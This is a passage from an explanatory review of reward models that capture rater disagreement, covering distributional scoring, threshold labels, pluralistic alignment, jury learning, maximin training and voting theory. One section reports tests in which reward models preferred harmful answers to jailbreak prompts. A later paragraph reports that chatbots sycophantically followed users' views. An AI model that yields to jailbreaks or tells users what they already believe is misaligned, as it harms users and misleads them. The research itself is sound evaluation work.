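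where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, so the range can have any shape.

The researchers tested both versions on comparisons in which raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer half the time and the less harmful one the other half. The reward models' inputs didn't include the instruction. A bell-curve model trained on the helpfulness votes alone attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves, and one trained on the harmlessness votes alone attributed 77%. The figure fell to 53% for a model trained on the mixture, which correctly indicated that its inputs were missing relevant information.

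They then collected jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and paired a harmful answer to each with a safe one. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of the pairs. When the researchers ranked answers by average score, the distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often, in 31% and 32% of pairs. Those rates fell to 20% and 13% when the researchers ranked answers by the bottom end of the range, so that an answer needed a decent score under both instructions. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by about two points compared with the standard model.

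The improvement therefore came from the cautious ranking rule, which needs a range of scores. The experiment tested which answers the reward models preferred and didn't train a chatbot with them. The disagreement also came from two sets of instructions, and caution makes obvious sense when one of them is about avoiding harm. If people have different tastes, the same rule would penalize an answer that half of them love.

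### What comparisons leave open about the spread

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons can't fully determine the means and standard deviations in a bell-curve model. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The denominator in the formula is $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1$, so A wins $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, of the votes. Doubling every mean and standard deviation doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so A still wins 84%. The vote shares for every other pair also stay the same, so no number of comparisons can reveal which set of values is right. The plain Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem because its formula fixes the amount of noise.

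Raters only compare answers to the same request, so we could also double the values for one request and leave the others unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether people disagree more about answers to one request than to another.

Doubling every mean and standard deviation doesn't change how a cautious rule ranks the answers to a request, since a score such as the mean minus one standard deviation doubles too. But most datasets have only two answers per request, which creates a worse ambiguity because the votes don't show which answer has the larger standard deviation. Suppose A's mean is 0.25 higher than B's. A wins 60% of the votes whether the standard deviations are 0.28 for A and 0.96 for B or the reverse. The cautious rule picks A in the first case and B in the second. A reward model can only choose between these cases by generalizing from other requests.

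### How two thresholds fix the spread

Fang's team prove that absolute judgments solve the problem. Suppose raters also report whether an answer is above each of two fixed levels, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, such as "acceptable" and "excellent". If a share $q$ of raters place it above a level $\tau$, then $q = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu-\tau}{s}\right)$. Let $z$ be the point on the standard bell curve with a share $q$ below it. The two levels give two equations:

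$$\mu - \tau_1 = s z_1, \qquad \mu - \tau_2 = s z_2$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}$$

and either equation then gives the mean. Suppose 90% of raters place an answer above 0 and 50% place it above 1. Then $z_1$ is 1.28 and $z_2$ is 0, so the standard deviation is $1/1.28$, or about 0.78, and the mean is 1. If only 70% had placed it above 0, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 1.91. A direct vote between two such answers would be 50/50 and would reveal nothing about the difference.

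Odor sliders provide these thresholds directly. With 49 ratings of a molecule from 0 to 100, a researcher can count how many are above 30 and how many are above 70, or compute the mean and standard deviation. The full ratings also show whether a bell curve describes them reasonably well. In the first section's example of a panel split over "warm", 25 people rated the molecule 0 and 24 rated it 60. With thresholds at 10 and 50, 49% of the ratings are above each, so $z_1$ equals $z_2$ and the formula divides by zero.

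Absolute ratings do have a weakness that comparisons avoid. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) gives the example of two people who rank three movies in the same order, but one rates them 1, 4 and 7 and the other rates them 7, 8 and 9. A threshold at 6 would make them appear to disagree about two of the movies. In the notation of the first section, a person's offset $b_j$ cancels out when they compare two items, but differences in offsets add to the spread of absolute ratings across people. A developer who wants to measure the spread of tastes should remove the offsets first, which requires knowing who gave each rating.

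Graded comparisons, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", are a compromise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually handle these grades by adding a margin or a scaling factor to the Bradley-Terry loss, without modeling how raters choose a grade. The paper instead treats the grades as ordered categories, with "significantly better" as a second threshold on the difference between two answers. The grades then show how widely that difference varies, without requiring raters to rate an answer on its own.

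### Tests on four preference datasets

Fang's team tested the threshold method on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. None of the training data had human threshold labels, so the researchers made their own by scoring every answer with Skywork, an existing reward model, or with one of two DeepSeek language models. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores.

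The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The last column gives the range across the three sources of threshold labels.

| Training data | Size of base model (parameters) | Bradley-Terry | Bell curve | Bell curve with thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
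| HelpSteer2 | 1 billion | 72.2% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | 1 billion | 69.1% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| PersonalLLM | 1 billion | 71.3% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |
| MultiPref | 8 billion | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |

Without thresholds, the bell-curve model beat Bradley-Terry in three rows and lost in three. With thresholds, it did much better on MultiPref, but its best result in the other rows was less than three points above Bradley-Terry. On a second test, PPE-P, the best version with thresholds was ahead by only 0.1 to 1.4 points.

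These gains may not come from modeling disagreement. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above any model in the table, so the new models may simply have learned from its labels which answers are good. Fang and colleagues' comparison models were not trained on those labels. A better control would be a Bradley-Terry model that is trained on the same labels and gives each answer a single score.

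The threshold labels also contain no human disagreement. Each comes from one automated judge, so a wide spread may only mean that the judge's labels were hard for the reward model to predict. In PersonalLLM, even the "raters" are ten reward models. The best evidence for the method is a simulation with known spreads and labels generated from the simulated raters' own utilities, where the model recovered both the means and the spreads. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4, so a developer could repeat the experiment with threshold labels based on human scores.

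### Clustered ratings and diffusion reward models

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diffusion Reward Models* that human ratings of AI answers often form separate clusters. A bell curve can't represent separate clusters because it has only one peak. Among HelpSteer2 answers with several helpfulness ratings, 43.5% had ratings at least 2 points apart on the 0-to-4 scale, 28.2% had separated clusters, and 24.3% had both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, annotators took opposite sides on 45.6% of pairs, and 37.2% of pairs had separated clusters.

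These percentages are weak evidence of real camps because each answer had few raters. Suppose four people rate an answer, and each gives it a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. This distribution has a single peak, but about 39% of the time the four ratings will skip a score between the lowest and the highest. If such a gap counts as separated clusters, chance alone could produce more of them than the researchers found.

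Their model can still represent clusters if they exist. A language model first converts the request and the answer into a list of numbers. A small network then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those numbers, until a score is left. Different starting noise can lead to different scores, so repeating the process 32 times gives a distribution of scores, which can have any number of peaks.

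The researchers measured the distance between these distributions and the human ratings in HelpSteer2, so lower is better. Their simplest baseline predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every answer.

| Quality rated | Distance measure | Diffusion model | Same distribution for every answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 |
| | Jensen-Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 |
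| | Manhattan | 0.907 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Wasserstein | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| | Jensen-Shannon | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| | Manhattan | 1.006 | 0.994 |

The model clearly learned something about individual answers' helpfulness. For correctness, the baseline won on two of the three measures.

The model's scores also formed clusters more often when people disagreed more. They clustered for 37.6% of the answers whose helpfulness ratings were within a point of each other, 55.5% of those with ratings at least 2 points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. Because more than a third of the answers that people nearly agreed on still got clustered scores, a developer couldn't treat clusters as a reliable sign that people are divided.

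### The case for a single score

Defenders of the ordinary reward model can point out that a distribution has to be reduced to one number before training can use it. Reinforcement learning raises the average of a single score, and choosing the best of several answers requires a ranking. A developer can rank by the mean, by a low percentile or by the mean minus some multiple of the standard deviation. Each of these is still a single score, so modeling the distribution is only worthwhile if it makes that score better.

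So far the gains from adding the spread are small. When Wang and colleagues chose among candidate answers by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations instead of the mean alone, accuracy rose by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. In Fang's experiments, the bell-curve model without thresholds was no better than Bradley-Terry overall. Fang's team notes that a 2025 thesis by Evan Frick reached a similar result.

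The diffusion model did somewhat better than two fairly similar single-score models. It averaged 66.2 over a set of reward-model benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, which had the same training data, and 64.3 for FsfairX, which supplied its language encoder. Chatbots trained with it also scored a little higher, for example 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 71.5 for ArmoRM and 73.6 for FsfairX. Wang's team generally used the mean of its sampled scores as the reward, so learning a distribution may help even if the developer then discards everything except the average. A version of Skywork that outputs a single score had the highest benchmark average, 76.9. Its training data differed, so this doesn't show that single scores are better, only that a reward model can do very well without a distribution.

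The spread was more useful for deciding when not to trust the reward model. On RMB, one of the benchmarks, Wang's team set aside the 30% of decisions where the score distributions overlapped most, and accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 points. A single-score model could do something similar by setting aside the pairs with the closest scores, so a distributional model should be judged by whether it does better than that. Close scores alone don't show whether people are indifferent between two answers or firmly divided. A developer might pick either answer in the first case and ask the user in the second. A distributional model can't make this distinction either if it is trained only on anonymous single votes.

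## Whose judgments an AI system should follow when people differ

Suppose a hotel has to choose one scent for its lobby. A model predicts exactly how pleasant every guest will find each of three candidates, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 50 is neutral. The guests fall into three groups.

| | Scent A | Scent B | Scent C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group (40% of guests) | 90 | 55 | 60 |
| Second group (30%) | 50 | 55 | 60 |
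| Third group (30%) | 20 | 55 | 30 |
| Average rating | 57 | 55 | 51 |
| Guests who dislike it | 30% | 0% | 30% |

Scent A has the highest average rating. Nobody dislikes B, and its lowest rating is higher than the lowest for A or C, so a rule that protects the worst-off group picks B. C wins a vote against either of the others, by 60% to 40% over A and 70% to 30% over B. C has the lowest average, but a reward model trained on these votes would still score it highest, because the model's scores follow the Borda count. The model makes no errors, so improving it wouldn't settle the choice, and the hotel has to decide which rule is fair to its guests.

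If the hotel could scent each room separately, every guest could have their favorite and the average would rise to 70.5. Predictions about individuals are therefore most useful when people don't have to share the result. A chatbot's reply usually goes to one person, like the scent in a private room, but a rule about which requests it refuses applies to everyone, like the scent in the lobby.

The rules also rely on different features of the ratings. If the first group habitually rated everything 50 points lower, the votes and the order of the averages would stay the same, but the worst-off rule would switch from B to A. A developer who uses that rule has to know whether people who give low ratings are unhappy or just use the slider differently.

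People may also exaggerate to get their way. Under the average rule, the third group could rate A at 0 instead of 20, which would lower A's average to 51 and make the hotel choose B. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists rules that prevent this as one option for AI developers. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows one person chosen at random, so nobody gains by lying. The hotel would then have a 40% chance of choosing A and a 30% chance each of choosing B or C.

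### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways an AI system can serve people who disagree. The table applies them to the question of whether a scent is pleasant, when 70% of people like it and 30% don't.

| Form | What the system does | Its answer about the scent | What it needs to predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overton pluralism | Presents all the reasonable answers | Most people like it, but some find it cloying | Which answers a substantial share of people accept |
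| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a chosen perspective | You will probably dislike it | What a particular person or group would say |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a population does | Yes, 70% of the time | The whole distribution of answers |

Overton pluralism takes its name from the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. It requires ratings of how acceptable each answer is, because a count of favorites can miss an answer that everyone accepts but nobody puts first. Sorensen's team suggests surveying people, grouping similar answers and dropping those with too little support. The danger is false balance, where a fringe view appears beside a common one as if they had equal support. A system can reduce it by stating how much support each answer has, which requires soft labels. An earlier system combined several models trained on different communities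 and used another model to summarize their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several views.

Personalization is a kind of steerable pluralism, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and it needs a model of individual raters. Steering toward a broad group is riskier because the system may produce a stereotype of that group. Developers also have to decide which perspectives to rule out.

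Distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to simulate a survey, but it serves individuals badly. If 70% of people would answer yes to a question and the system says yes 70% of the time, it will match a randomly chosen person's answer with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58%, whereas always saying yes would match 70% of people. The method also needs a specific population to imitate, and it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

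### Juries of predicted raters

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the people who run a system choose whose judgments count. A forum moderator specifies a jury of twelve, such as six women and six men divided evenly among four racial groups. The system draws matching raters at random from its training data, predicts how toxic each would find a new comment on a scale from 0 to 4, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with other randomly drawn juries with the same makeup and reports the median result.

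Suppose the model predicts that Black raters would score a comment at 2.0 and everyone else would score it at 0.8, and the forum removes comments that average above 1. A 12-person jury with one Black member gives an average of 0.9, so the comment stays. A jury with three gives 1.1, so the forum removes it. The system can search for the smallest change to a jury that reverses its verdict, which for the first jury is replacing two members with Black raters. This shows a moderator how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury.

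Gordon's team tested the model on comments that were not in its training data. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A version whose only information about the raters was their demographic groups was off by 0.81, and a standard model that makes one prediction for everyone was off by 0.90. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 with the standard model to 0.65 with the team's model.

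The researchers then asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar platforms to design juries, and were able to analyze 16 of them. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of raters would have supplied, and they changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The choice of jury therefore matters, but the study doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. The form let moderators choose members only by gender, race and politics, which probably encouraged them to think about fairness in those terms.

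The gain in accuracy may not carry over to reward models. A model that predicts ratings on a fixed scale can do well just by learning which raters are strict. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding one constant per rater made a toxicity model far more accurate. Strictness matters when a forum removes everything above a threshold, but it doesn't affect which of two chatbot answers a rater prefers, because it shifts both scores by the same amount.

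### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a chatbot with the rule that chose scent B. Their method doesn't need to know the raters' demographics:

1. It starts with several reward models, one for each group that the developer expects to find.
2. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups settle.
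3. At each step of the chatbot's training, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score, then adjusts the chatbot to raise that score.

The last step can mislead because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. One group can look better off just because its reward model gives higher numbers. The developer has to put the groups' scores on a common scale, which comparisons alone don't provide.

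The researchers first tested how well a single reward model predicts a minority's preferences. They used the language model GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model predicted 72% of the first group's choices and 42% of the second's, which is worse than guessing.

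They then compared chatbots, again with GPT-4 as the judge. In three tests, the smaller group preferred the maximin chatbot's answers to the original model's 56% to 60% of the time. For chatbots trained with a single reward model, the figure was 45% to 46% with ten-to-one data and 52% to 54% with equal groups. The maximin chatbot seems to have learned from equal groups too, so the fairer estimate of its gain is 2 to 8 points. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the tests used only 50 prompts.

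A later paper, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), also reports that maximin training serves a minority worse as its share of the raters falls, and attributes this to inaccurate estimates of what the minority wants. It proposes learning traits the groups share, so that data from the majority also helps the minority.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) identifies another weakness, in a related method that minimizes the largest loss of any group. Suppose one group's loss is 10 whatever the developer does, while another's is 8 and could fall to 2. Helping the second group would leave the largest loss at 10, so the method does not favor doing so. The paper instead compares each group's result with the best that group could have had.

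The worst-off rule also ignores group size. If 99% of the hotel's guests rated scent A at 90 and 1% rated it at 20, the rule would still choose B, and nearly everyone would get a scent they rated 35 points lower. That might be reasonable if the 1% had asthma, but it is hard to defend if they merely disliked the smell.

### Personal reward models

A developer can avoid choosing between groups by learning a separate reward for each user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do this with a few comparisons from each person. An encoder network condenses these comparisons into a short list of numbers that describes the user. The reward model then scores an answer using both the answer and those numbers.

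In the researchers' main test with chatbot answers, half the simulated users always preferred the more helpful answer and half the more honest one. The personal model predicted about 75% of choices correctly. An ordinary reward model predicted only 50%, because the test included only pairs on which the two kinds of user disagreed, so any single score was wrong about one of them every time. With four kinds of user, who sometimes agreed, the personal model predicted 61% of choices correctly and the ordinary model 53%.

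Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this method can fail without any obvious sign. The reward model sometimes learns to ignore the numbers that describe the user, and so becomes an ordinary reward model again. They detected this by reversing all of a user's choices. A working encoder should give this imaginary opposite user roughly the opposite numbers, but in the failed cases the numbers barely changed. They added a training penalty for when the two descriptions aren't opposites, and they report that it reduces these failures and improves predictions.

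The newest test with real people is less encouraging. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's reward into a shared part and a personal part. They fitted the model to 200 people from Community Alignment, a large collection of preferences between chatbot answers, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. Removing every personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For 60 new people, a personal part learned from five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points less accurate, and more comparisons only brought the difference back to zero. The personal parts didn't help on PRISM either, where they had far less data per person.

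Their method can find personal differences when these are strong. On artificial data in which users often had opposite preferences, a user's own reward predicted 91% of choices, while a shared reward predicted 52%. Real people may differ less, or less consistently, than simulated users. The differences may also exist but be undetectable by this method, because it represents each answer using the internal features of Skywork, a reward model trained to give one score for everyone.

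General reward models also do poorly on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of individual users' preferences, and larger models don't necessarily do better. In one model family, a version with 20 billion parameters scored 63% to 67% across three topics, while one with 7 billion scored 66% to 75%.

### Steering from anonymous feedback

Poddar's method needs a record of which comparisons came from the same rater. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) developed a method that learns from anonymous comparisons and then adapts to a new user, described in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. It represents each option as a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected option from the chosen one. Suppose half the crowd wants a robot arm to reach left and half wants it to reach right. The differences average to zero, so the average would hide both preferences.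 But the differences still vary most along the left-right line, and principal component analysis, a standard technique, can find that line. The method keeps both directions along the line and, after a new user answers some comparisons, gives more weight to the direction that better predicts the answers.

This is consistent with the earlier result that anonymous votes can't show how much of a disagreement is lasting, because the method learns only which differences might matter. The new user's answers show which ones matter to that person.

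The researchers tested it on simulated driving and robot tasks, not on chatbots. In one test with a robot arm, the anonymous version predicted 93.5% of new users' choices, compared with 52% for Poddar's method. The results in a simulated kitchen, where users wanted different chores done, show that a system can predict users' choices well and still behave badly.

| Possible chores | Choices predicted, raters known | Choices predicted, raters anonymous | Chores completed, raters known | Chores completed, raters anonymous |
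| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 90% | 83% | 33% |
| 3 | 84% | 83% | 80% | 24% |
| 4 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 5% |

With four chores, removing the raters' identities lowered prediction accuracy by only six points, but the robot almost never did what the user wanted. A developer who tested only the reward model would have missed this failure.

### Acceptable answers that a single winner leaves out

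Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied what developers lose when they keep only the most popular answer. They give the example of when Malaysia became independent, which could be 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

The researchers recruited 20 Malaysians and wrote prompts based on local online discussions. For each prompt, three participants judged each of three AI-written answers on its own as acceptable or not. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would have discarded an answer that most raters accepted.

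The 79% is weaker evidence of cultural disagreement than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some participants defended a discarded answer on sensible local or practical grounds.

Chua's team also didn't train a reward model. A reward model scores every answer, so two acceptable answers can both score high. The harm comes if training then pushes a chatbot strongly toward whichever scores slightly higher. Developers can find out when this might happen by asking raters to judge each answer separately, since a forced choice can't show that a rater would accept both.

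### What voting theory rules out

Some problems would remain even if developers had unlimited data. An and Du list Arrow's theorem among the classic results that limit any method of combining preferences. It shows that with three or more options, no voting rule based on rankings can always meet a few modest requirements at once. One requirement is that the group's choice between two options shouldn't depend on how people rank a third.

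Majority preferences can also form a cycle, even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so whichever answer a chatbot gives, most people would prefer a different one. Halpern and colleagues describe a solution called a maximal lottery, which chooses among the answers at random so that no other answer, or mixture of answers, would beat it on average. In this example, it gives each answer a third of the time.

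They also compare how much average utility different rules can lose in the worst case. Suppose everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and their choices follow a Bradley-Terry model that multiplies utility differences by $\eta$, so people choose their preferred answer more reliably when $\eta$ is higher. For large $\eta$, the best possible average utility can be at least about $\eta$ times the average utility of the reward model's top answer. A maximal lottery limits this ratio to about $\eta/2$, and no rule that uses a single comparison per person can guarantee a lower one. The usual loss may be much smaller. A lottery can also give different answers to the same question on different days, which might be fine for poems but would be alarming for drug doses.

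A reward model can even reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose everyone likes a 200-word answer best, a 100-word answer second and a 1,000-word answer least. If the reward model can only multiply length by a fixed number, that number must be negative to rank the longest answer last, so the model scores the 100-word answer above the 200-word one. Real reward models use far more features than length, but Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that the same kind of failure can occur in richer models.

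Rules that favor equality need more information than rules that count votes. In one example, an answer gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality might multiply the two halves' utilities, which gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second. One comparison per person isn't enough for such a rule, because single votes can look the same whether people are indifferent or bitterly divided. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of preference is. This is another reason for developers to record which comparisons came from the same rater.

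### Objections to serving everyone's judgments

Some disagreements have a right answer. If 30% of raters believe something false about a medicine, a chatbot shouldn't present their belief as one reasonable view among several. Sorensen and colleagues likewise limit Overton pluralism to questions without an established correct answer. However, they count an answer as correct if it "can be conclusively verified" or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. By that definition, a false answer counts as correct if nearly everyone believes it. Developers would do better to check facts against evidence and use raters for the questions that remain. It can be hard to tell which questions those are, as the example of Malaysian independence shows.

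Personalization can also flatter people or divide them. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, note that an assistant can express every view across its users while telling each one only what they already believe. A personal reward model could make this worse, since a user who always prefers agreement would teach it to agree. Vishwarupe and colleagues want assistants to admit the limits of their views, to point out when a user's opinion conflicts with other reasonable ones, and to change position in response to reasons rather than pressure. In small tests on contested questions, the older models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to follow the user's view and scored poorly on having good reasons for changing their answers.

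One reply is that developers can personalize style without personalizing facts or moral judgments. Zhang and colleagues found that length and formatting were among the most common causes of disagreement about AI answers, and adapting these to the user seems mostly harmless. But style can't always be separated from content, because a user who likes short answers may never see the caveats.

Critics also say that the raters don't represent the people the system affects. Gordon and colleagues estimate that their original dataset amounts to a jury that is 74% White. A moderator can give underrepresented groups more seats, but the predictions for those seats still depend on the raters who took part. For example, only 54 of the 11,262 raters in the test data were Hispanic conservative men. If a moderator gave this group three of the twelve seats, a quarter of the votes in every verdict would depend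 on the ratings of 54 people. That may still be fairer than giving the group half a percent of the influence, its share of the raters. Giving a group more seats doesn't help if none of its members are in the data.

Group labels also predict individuals poorly. In Gordon's results, knowing only the raters' groups produced about a third of the improvement that came from knowing both the groups and the individuals, and demographic information barely predicted taste in faces or art. These results favor modeling individuals, but groups can still matter when deciding who should have a say. Most of the moderators who gave extra seats to certain groups did so because the comments targeted those groups, a reason that would hold even if group membership did not predict a person's ratings.

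### Where smell misleads

Smell is a useful case for studying prediction, but it makes choosing whose judgments to follow look easier than it often is. Liking a scent seldom harms anyone else, although strong perfume in a shared office is an exception, and the hotel guests who rate the scents are also the people who have to smell them. When a chatbot helps someone write a cruel message about a coworker, the user and a rater who finds it funny may both be delighted. The coworker rated nothing, so averaging, voting and protecting the worst-off rater all leave out the harm to the coworker. Developers have to count the effects on such people separately or forbid some answers regardless of what the raters prefer.

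People don't have to justify their taste in smells, so a developer can predict how someone will rate vanilla and act on that without asking why. For other judgments, the reasons matter. Disliking someone's religion isn't a good enough reason to treat it as shameful, and if a rater calls a comment containing a slur harmless, it matters whether they understood the slur. Chua's team asked for a short written reason with every rating, which would help a developer find this out.

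Arguments also change moral views, but they rarely change taste. No argument will make androstenone smell of vanilla to someone whose receptors make it smell of sweat, but someone may change their mind about whether a chatbot should discuss a risky drug after learning how people use it. The first section's formula treats any difference between a person's two ratings of the same item as noise. But if the person changed their mind for a good reason, averaging the two ratings mixes their current view with one they have given up.

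For contested moral questions, developers could ask raters to judge an answer, read the best arguments on each side, and judge it again. The later judgments would usually be a better guide, as long as the raters were responding to the arguments rather than to the majority's opinion.
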